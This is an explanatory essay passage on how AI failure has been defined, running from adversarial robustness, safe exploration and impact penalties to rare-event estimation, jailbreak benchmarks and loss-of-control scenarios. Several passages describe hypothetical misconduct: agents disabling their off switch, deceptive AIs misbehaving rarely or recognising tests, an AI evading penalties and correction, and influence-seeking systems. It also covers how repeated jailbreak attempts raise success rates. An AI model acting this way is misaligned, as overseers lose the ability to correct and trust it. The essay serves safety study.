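Certified defences replace the search for an attack with a proof that none exists within a certain distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding random noise to a picture many times, classifying every noisy copy and returning the most common answer. A small change to the original picture barely shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. They prove that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

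R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

σ is the amount of noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier calls 90% of the noisy copies a cat and 10% a dog, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. On this scale, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

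Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They could certify correct answers for 49% of the pictures against changes smaller than 0.5, and for 12% against changes smaller than 3. Because they estimated the probabilities by sampling, a certificate could be wrong, though they could make the chance of that as small as they liked.

A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A classifier that called every picture a cat would earn a certificate of unlimited size, so Cohen and colleagues count only answers that are both certified and correct. A certificate also covers only the kind of change considered in the proof. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible but counts as a large change by the usual measures.

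### Which attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. The usual example in the literature was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car would misread. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, and that wind already knocks signs down. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers want the stream and will tolerate the cropping. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

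Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences caused more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which made this attack easier. A designer who defined failure as an error under small changes to the input could accept the extra mistakes, but a company that wanted fewer successful attacks might not.

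Gilmer and colleagues also tested a model with the best available defence for handwritten digits. They altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy for a person to read, and the model got every one wrong. When they instead drew a random line across a digit, they usually needed about six tries to cause an error. These results did not contradict the claim made for the defence, which covered only small changes to each pixel, but these attackers had no reason to stay within that limit.

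Another problem is that the formula uses the worst change to each picture but then averages over pictures, so it does not measure the worst failure a user could meet. A model with 99% accuracy under attack could fail every time on the kind of picture that matters most.

Gilmer's paper notes that Goodfellow, one of its co-authors, disagreed with part of it. He thought that the total number of errors usually mattered less than whether attackers could find them easily and repeat them, so designers should estimate how often attackers will appear and choose a model accordingly. Neither his argument nor the one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) depends on anyone attacking a stop sign. The 2019 paper gives another reason to study small changes, which is that they reveal a large difference between how machines and people make decisions.

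The objection is strong against claims about security but weaker against the research as basic science. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes to inputs as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions trained models on the measure itself and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

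### Adversarial robustness by 2026

The toy problem of classifying attacked pictures correctly is still unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended classifiers whose newest entries date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 75.28% of attacked pictures correctly, up from 46% for Mądry and colleagues' model in 2017, though the two faced different attacks. The more robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

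These figures make it possible to apply Goodfellow's test. If the undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of the pictures it receives are attacked. The share will not be that high in a photo album. It might be in a filter for banned images, but the people trying to get past the filter do not limit themselves to small changes.

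Defences against one kind of change often do little against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 16 models faced nine types of attack and, in the worst case, did worse than random guessing. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a robust classifier does not necessarily sort pictures as people do. One of the ImageNet classifiers it tested got 75% of clean pictures right and 53.6% under a strong attack.

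Certification has become a field of its own, with an international competition between verification tools (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The basic difficulty is still that exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). Verifiers must either approximate, and so fail to certify some safe inputs, or spend much more time computing.

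Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call resistance to small changes "largely unsolved to this day". They agree with Gilmer and colleagues that it is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Still, the problem had clear rules, and researchers could compare their results. Rando and colleagues argue that even the rules are unclear for language models, where the usual measure is the attack success rate.

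### Two routes

An error rate does not measure what happens after the error. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination through a corridor or across a roof. In the corridor, it has a 2% chance of spilling something, which a cleaner can mop up. On the roof, it has a 0.1% chance of falling off, after which nobody can recover it. The robot will cross the roof if its designers told it to minimize its error rate, and take the corridor if they told it to avoid states it cannot leave.

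| Rule | Corridor | Roof | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% expected failures per trip | 2%, forbidden | 0.1%, allowed | Roof |
| The robot must always be able to return | Allowed | Forbidden | Corridor |
| At least a 98% chance of being able to return | 100%, allowed | 99.9%, allowed | Either |
| Expected cost of at most 0.05, if a spill costs 1 and a fall costs 100 | 0.02, allowed | 0.1, forbidden | Corridor |

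The cap on failures selects the roof because it counts a spill and a fall as one failure each. Designers can correct this by giving the fall more weight, as in the last row, but then the result depends on the weight they choose. With these limits, a weight below 50 would make the roof acceptable again. The rule that the robot must be able to return needs no such number, but it places no limit on spills.

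The difference grows with repetition. Over 1,000 trips in the corridor, the robot will spill about 20 times on average. Over 1,000 trips on the roof, it has a 63% chance of falling before it completes them all.

### A rule about getting back

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and many of its methods assume that the world is ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an ergodic world as one in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The real world is not like this, since an agent that crashes a helicopter cannot undo the crash. The paper appeared before most of the work on accidents and adversarial examples, and later researchers used it as a starting point.

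Moldovan and Abbeel propose that an agent should explore only in ways that preserve its ability to return home. Its designers choose a safety level, δ, and the agent must have at least that probability of getting back if they recall it. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require certainty, because almost every real action has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of being unable to return each time it crosses a roof. At a safety level of 98%, it may cross at most 20 times before the recall, because the rule covers the whole outing and 0.999²¹ is just below 98%.

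The agent must also know how to get back. Suppose it has two equally likely maps, the only way home is to the left on one and to the right on the other, and a wrong turn can't be undone. A way home exists in either case, but the agent has only a 50% chance of finding it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works often enough across all the maps the agent considers possible. Finding out whether such a plan exists is NP-hard in general, so their program enforces a stricter condition that it can check quickly. This keeps the guarantee but rules out some safe explorations. They then solve the resulting problem with the same mathematics engineers use to cap expected costs.

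In a simulation, a rover explored two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. It could go down steep slopes but not climb back up them. Without the rule, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 units at a safety level of 98% and 35,975 at 70%. Moderate caution improved the rover's work because a stuck rover can't gather any more information. But a designer who cared only about the map would have chosen 70% and accepted a much higher risk of losing the rover.

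Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, obtained similar guarantees with less computation. Their agent starts from states it knows to be safe and explores outwards cautiously.

### Learning to undo

These methods worked only in environments small enough for exact planning. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) simultaneously trained an agent to do a task and to undo it. A second learned policy, the reset policy, tries to return the agent to where it started and estimates how likely it is to succeed. The program checks this estimate before each action, and if it is too low, blocks the action and sends the agent back. The reset policy combines detection with prevention because it tries to recognise an irreversible action before the agent takes it.

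In one small grid world, a stricter threshold led to 78% fewer occasions when a person would have had to intervene. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many interventions as an ordinary learner and eventually did as well. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many and performed better in the end, probably because it spent less time at the bottom.

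The agent still needed some interventions because it made some of its mistakes before it had learned which actions it could undo. The experiments also use a mild version of an unrecoverable state, in which the robot cannot return by itself but a person can put it back. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible after the reset policy has failed a set number of times, and a human then restarts the experiment. This definition is sensible for a laboratory trying to reduce manual resets, but less reassuring where nobody can reach the robot, such as on Mars.

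### Putting a price on what cannot be undone

A strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid making an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore charge the agent a price. At each step it receives

reward − β × deviation,

where the deviation measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline and β sets how much that matters. If β is well chosen, the agent will walk around a vase to avoid the charge but will still break eggs, because the omelette is worth it.

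The simplest deviation measure asks whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. If it cannot, the charge is 1, the maximum. But an agent that has already broken one vase then pays nothing extra for breaking another 99. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with relative reachability, which compares how easily the agent can reach every possible state *s*:

deviation = average over all *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(now, *s*), 0).

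R measures how reachable *s* is, from 0 for impossible to 1. The agent gets a penalty for every state it has put out of reach, and no reward for making new ones reachable. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simpler measure, it pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck, because moving the box anywhere would have brought the same penalty. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path and left the box where someone could still move it.

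Even this measure does not grow in proportion to the damage. A room with ten vases, each whole or broken, and nothing else of interest has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all ten makes 1,023 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.999, which is only about twice as large for ten times the damage. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

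The choice of baseline causes other problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to stop irreversible changes that have nothing to do with it. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. But for a car on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment means crashing, so spilling coffee incurs no penalty by comparison.

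Some versions of the penalty also led the agent to disable its off switch. Disabling the switch did not reduce the number of states the agent could reach, so a measure that penalized only reductions did not discourage it. An agent can therefore avoid irreversible damage without being corrigible.

A penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a rule. In the example of the two routes, suppose the roof saves time worth 1 point and a fall causes the maximum deviation of 1. The expected penalty is 0.001 × β, so the robot takes the roof unless β is above 1,000. With β that high, it would refuse almost any useful action that closed off many possibilities, including some its owners wanted.

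Krakovna and colleagues wrote that exact relative reachability was impractical in anything more complex than a grid world, because it compares every pair of states. Researchers are still studying the underlying mathematics, as in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026). An AI agent with access to a company's computers faces far more states than any program could list. A tested backup that the agent has no permission to delete is a cruder way to keep the old state within reach, but it does not require measuring reachability.

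## 2016–2026: average failure rates and the rare disastrous failure

If every mistake a system makes is small, its average failure rate is almost all its owner needs to know. But a system with an excellent average can still be unacceptable if a single mistake could be ruinous. Paul Christiano defined two research problems based on this difference, one in 2016 and one in 2021, and they call for different mitigations.

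### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's "Learning with Catastrophes" (2016) defines a catastrophe as anything so bad that people will not accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He sets no minimum number of deaths.

In Christiano's setup, an agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each of a series of episodes. During training, a judge can examine any record of what the agent saw and did, whether the situation was real or invented, and decide whether the agent's behavior was catastrophic. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. Christiano measures a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and, separately, by the total reward if none happens, so that a small risk of catastrophe is still visible when the reward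 is large.

Christiano assumes that some way of acting is never catastrophic, whatever happens. That assumption would be false if the judge looked only at outcomes, since a tree can fall on even the most careful driver. The judge should therefore mark an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation that people could expect it to handle.

Christiano proposed training the agent against a second AI system that simulates the world and tries to make the agent cause a catastrophe. Developers could in principle search every possible situation for catastrophic failures and train the agent on each one until none remained, but this would take far too long. Under Christiano's proposal, the agent starts a real episode only after it has completed a set number of simulated ones without causing a catastrophe. This is adversarial training, as used for image classifiers,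 but it isn't limited to small changes to the input. It works only as well as the second system finds situations that lead to catastrophe, and Christiano did not expect it to be enough on its own.

### When retraining is enough

The 2021 problem, low-stakes alignment, leaves catastrophes out. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. Christiano also gives a formal version. An AI makes T decisions. The most that any one of them can cost, if the AI behaves well ever after, is ρ. The AI makes k further decisions before its developers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one. The goal is to keep its total shortfall, compared with an AI that does what people want, within a fixed multiple of

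ρ × k × √T.

Because of the square root, the shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the fixed multiple is 1, the limit on the shortfall is 100,000 after a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is 0.01 per decision. When the AI meets unfamiliar inputs, it may do badly for a while, but it improves once developers retrain it on the new data. Since no single decision does much harm, the AI does little harm while it adjusts, and developers can wait for difficult cases to happen instead of having to foresee them all.

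Suppose each of the million decisions is normally worth 1 unit, but any one of them could destroy the value of all the rest. Then ρ is a million, and the limit is 100,000 times the total value at stake, so an AI could destroy everything on its first day and still be well within the limit. The formula is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the AI can do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with that total.

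Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks. He also assumes that developers can tell good decisions from bad ones, because that is the difficulty he wanted to isolate. "Low-stakes" decisions can still do harm together. If people cannot understand what an AI is doing, thousands of steps that each look minor can make things steadily worse.

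Whether a situation is low-stakes depends on both the AI and its surroundings. A spending limit or a backup reduces ρ, while faster detection and retraining reduce k. The situation is not low-stakes if AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people, because retraining then comes too late.

### The injury filter

Christiano also proposed an experiment on the high-stakes problem, and Redwood Research ran it on a task where nobody could get hurt. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to stop a language model from writing about injuries to fictional characters. The model was given three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the filter, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and the program generated new sentences until one scored low enough. They called a sentence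 a "catastrophe" if it introduced an injury and the filter let it through.

Ziegler and colleagues accepted only sentences with a score below about 0.002. This threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences but hardly affected the quality of the stories. In direct comparisons, people preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time. The strict threshold did little harm because the program could always generate another sentence. A surgeon's assistant or a trading agent might not have that option, and Ziegler and colleagues say the result may not carry over to other tasks.

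Contractors then looked for injuries that the filter would miss, and the team retrained it on what they found. After retraining, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 20 minutes to 44 unaided, and from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool.

The adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the filter missed two of them before the training and two after it. With two misses in 2,447, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.26% at 95% confidence, and the test was much too small to show whether the training had halved it.

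In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler told Filan that search times and miss rates matter for different reasons. A search through unusual inputs might expose an AI that would make a treacherous turn once it saw a clear sign that testing was over. A deceptive AI might instead misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably miss it but often enough to succeed eventually in widespread use. Only a very low failure rate on ordinary inputs would rule out this random misbehavior. Ziegler had hoped for "many nines" of reliability, as in 99.999%, and called the results "a little bit disappointing".

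In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote that the project "fell well short" of its target of a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and that the first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the filter gave a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, so the filter was trained on few blatant ones. The team also suspected that the filter had learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples rather than more about injuries.

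The later post also criticises the choice of task. The filter could fail because it did not understand a sentence, and a larger model would understand more. The catastrophes that most worry the team, such as an AI hacking the data centre it runs in, require skill. An AI capable of that should also be capable of not doing it, so the useful question is whether training can make it refrain. The team did not think the result refuted adversarial training, since its own mistakes could have been the cause, and it still considered the method one of the most promising.

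### Failures too rare to test for

Even if a filter had many nines of reliability, this would be hard to verify. Suppose testers run a model 3 million times and see no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3 million runs, this equals 5% when p is about 1 in a million, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. But at 1 in a million, a billion uses would still produce 1,000 failures on average.

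To bring that upper limit down to one expected failure, the testers would need 3 billion tests without a failure. If even one failure is unacceptable, they would need about 58 billion to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in a billion uses is below 5%. All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people send language models billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a billion people running agents continuously, in which case even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating real use, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this method also loses precision when the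 behaviour is rare enough.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the general task low probability estimation. Counting failures in a sample works for probabilities above roughly one divided by the number of tests. Well below that, the count is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates miss real dangers, but overestimates also do harm by causing false alarms and sending auditors to the wrong places.

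### Making rare failures common

Angell and colleagues use a standard statistical method, importance sampling. They make a deliberately less safe version of a model, collect its answers, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. Each harmful answer counts as

(its probability in the original model) ÷ (its probability in the unsafe version).

For example, suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 10. Among 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000, for a total of 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. A thousand answers from the original would probably have included no harmful ones.

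In tests on small open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They found that innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

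The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it seldom produces a kind of harm that the original produces, its few examples of that harm get enormous weights, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that the estimate can then collapse. Angell and colleagues could check their estimates against 10,000 answers per question from the original model, but checking one-in-a-billion failures this way would require too many answers to be feasible.

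### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave each query a probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and as the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them rises in a fairly regular way.

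If p is the probability of failure on the worst query in a group of n, the method assumes that −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, which shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A company that tested only 1,000 queries, once each, would probably have seen no failures.

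Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on choices such as whether to seek power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, who can fix the problem before release, but less helpful when a decision depends on whether a risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million.

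The method fits its line to only the ten worst queries, so an unlucky sample can skew its forecast. It also assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, whereas attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast continuously during use, to estimate how much longer a model can operate at low risk. The method would then be used for detection instead of prevention, and developers would have a chance to notice when the queries changed.

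### Estimating a catastrophe nobody has seen

Both methods need harmful answers to occur somewhere, or at least to have a measurable chance of occurring. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes an approach that needs neither. In its example, an AI engineering assistant must never suggest anything like a doomsday device. Testers can search for inputs that lead to such a suggestion, but the search can fail if users later try something new, attackers search harder than the testers did, or the AI recognises the tests.

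The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action from the network's internal structure. Suppose a detector calls an action catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without ever observing one. But if the same cause activates all 20, the true probability could be 1%. The method therefore depends on finding such shared causes, especially in an AI that might be hiding something.

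A rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could still expose deception. An AI that only pretends to be safe will occasionally mistake a test for real use, perhaps once in a trillion times. A safe AI would hardly ever produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, so its probability of catastrophe could be far lower, even though both probabilities are tiny. ARC would then train the AI to reduce the estimate.

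Much of what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plan requires does not exist yet. ARC acknowledged that it did not know how to build the catastrophe detector the plan assumes, and that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. ARC's later account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that an estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. It also describes the work on finding structure in trained networks as full of "half-baked thoughts".

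The best results so far are for small networks with random weights. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, and its advantage was greatest for rare events. These networks are untrained, so they have no learned behaviour that could be hidden. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who now runs the centre, estimates about a 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

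### What an attack success rate counts

Most published safety tests of language models report an attack success rate, which measures failures much more common than one in a billion. The attacks are usually jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer a request it should refuse. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), researchers first used the measure for attacks that made small changes to images, where success meant that the model gave a wrong label. With a language model, someone has to judge whether the model's response counts as a successful attack.

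Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three ways of deciding. They tried eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests. They also sent each request to one of the models 100 times without any attack. The table gives the success rates for two of the attacks and for the repeated plain requests.

| How the judge decides | Attack A | Attack B | Plain requests, 100 tries each |
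|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases | 96.0% | 66.0% | 100% |
| A trained classifier scores it as harmful | 62.7% | 0% | 80% |
| A language model scores it against written criteria | 2.7% | 37.3% | 50% |

Attack A ranks best of the eight attacks under the first rule and worst under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers to it and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping. The classifier is stricter than the language model on Attack B but more lenient on Attack A, so no judge is consistently the strictest.

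The threshold matters too. The written criteria rate how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score for an answer that is not a refusal is

(specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8.

An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues would count it as a success because it scores above 0.5, but Angell and colleagues, who use a related judge, would not because they require at least 0.75.

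Judges' mistakes are a bigger problem when harmful answers are rare. If a judge recognises 90% of harmful answers but also flags 10% of harmless ones, a measured rate of 12% means a true rate of only (12 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 2.5%. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful answer. A company monitoring a model in use would have the same problem.

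### One try or a hundred

The number of tries matters as much as the choice of judge. An attack that works on a model 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. The rate per try shows how a model usually behaves, but the risk of a single disastrous answer also depends on how many times an attacker can try.

The calculation works only if the chance is the same for every request. Suppose instead that a model always answers 1 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 99. The average success rate is 1% on a single try and remains 1% after 100 tries per request. The single-try average therefore doesn't distinguish this model from one with a 1% chance of answering each request, which will eventually answer nearly any of them if asked repeatedly.

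Real models that rarely give a harmful answer when asked a question once are often much more likely to give one if an attacker keeps asking. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. In some cases, asking more often also changed which of two models looked safer.

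Benchmarks measure failure rates differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* uses the share of answers that break the rules, while Nguyen and colleagues use the share of requests that get at least one such answer. If a model answers each request 100 times and one of those answers breaks the rules, its failure rate is 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in published comparisons. Huang and colleagues (2023) had reported that their method succeeded 89% of the time and a rival only 31%, but they gave their own method 392 tries per request and the rival only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other. They also sent one model each of a set of plain requests 50 times, with its answers set to vary widely, and got at least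 one success for 83% of the requests. In another group's tests of the same model, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%. Much of the success of many elaborate attacks may therefore come from repeated tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same quantity. The requests also have to be harmful, but one published set included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Its ten requests about political activities had produced some of the highest success rates, but only one of them clearly broke the policy the test was supposed to enforce.

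Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the attack success rate rises with the number of tries, next to the same curve for plain requests. This would show whether a defence blocks harmful answers or only makes them less frequent. The curves would not measure how much harm an answer could do, which they want researchers to report separately. A defence could halve the attack success rate by stopping insults while leaving the most dangerous answers as easy to obtain as before.

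### Closing holes quickly

If persistent attackers will eventually succeed, a company can also try to limit how long each successful attack remains useful. A company using rapid response watches for new jailbreaks, trains a filter on the first few examples to block similar ones, and deploys it. The measure of failure is then how long a jailbreak keeps working and how much harm it allows in that time. In the terms of low-stakes alignment, rapid response reduces k.

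Two hypothetical companies have models that each give 50 harmful answers a day while a hole is open. The first has 2 holes a year and takes 60 days to close each, which leads to 6,000 harmful answers a year. The second has 12 holes but closes each in 2 days, which leads to 1,200. The first company would do better on a test of how easily attackers can find a hole, but the second does much less harm. However, if the first person through each hole could cause an irreversible disaster, the first company would have 2 disasters a year and the second 12. Rapid response can therefore lower the rate of harmful answers, but it is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe that must never happen.

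Updating a filter quickly also helps prevent failures. In a later post, Ziegler regrets that the injury team updated its filter only once while collecting the last set of examples. Contractors kept reusing the same simple tricks, and more frequent updates would have forced them to look for new ones.

But a company can respond only to failures it notices, and it cannot take back information it has already given out. Repeated correction may also teach an AI to evade correction. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes an AI that cheats on its tasks and tries to avoid penalties. Its developers detect the problem, regain control and retrain it. If avoiding penalties is still the AI's main goal, it now has a reason to prevent them from detecting the problem or regaining control next time. A powerful, widely used AI might succeed, and the developers would then see fewer failures, which would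 look like progress.

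## 2019–2026: loss of control, sudden or gradual

From 2019 onwards, more authors defined failure as people losing control, for example the ability to direct an AI system, switch it off or decide where their own society is heading. Failure rates and catastrophes, by contrast, both concern what an AI system does. People can lose control without any single harmful act, and perhaps without noticing.

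### A whimper and a bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano tells two stories about how AI could fail. He thinks failure will probably look different from the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

The first scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. In this scenario, machine learning will make the first kind of goal much easier to pursue, while progress on the second kind will be slower. Companies that use it to raise profits will eventually manipulate customers and capture regulators to do so, and police forces that use it to reduce complaints will eventually suppress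 the complaints.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a time. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. He calls this outcome "going out with a whimper", which is close to Bostrom's name for the slow existential catastrophes in his 2002 list.

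In the second story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and these systems perform well because doing so gains them influence. Testers who favour systems that seem honest will partly be selecting for skill at seeming honest. The systems are useful at first, but their behaviour changes once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects this to happen during a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance puts others in unfamiliar conditions, and those fail as well. Unlike an ordinary accident, this leaves people with capable systems that they can't get rid of. People could also lose control quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that the automated army ignores it.

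Both of Christiano's stories describe what happens if people fail at intent alignment, the preventive measure of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He also mentions reducing society's dependence on machines that could all fail at once, which would make recovery possible but might be very expensive. He has limited faith in detection because people may not act until they get a clear warning. Quickly fixing small failures works well when no single failure matters much, but it may also prevent the medium-sized failure that would have served as that warning.

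In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to cover, and that a vivid story could make readers forget the rest. For instance, AI-driven propaganda might leave everybody effectively insane, or AI systems might lock in a mistaken version of human values. Christiano answered that he was describing only the failure of intent alignment.

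Carl Shulman complained that the wording of Christiano's post had led readers, including a journalist at Vox, to imagine a future without robot armies, although AI systems would end up controlling the means of force. Christiano conceded that he had understated the end state but defended his emphasis. He argued that by the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is far too late, so the blame belongs to the point where things got out of control. The main practical advantage of defining failure as a loss of control is that it places the failure before anyone has died, when prevention is still possible.

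### Many small disruptions

A slow failure can also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Faked recordings have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and household devices have given criminals new ways into power grids and communication networks. Then an AI-driven attack cuts the power on three continents. Markets, already destabilised by AI trading, crash. Riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

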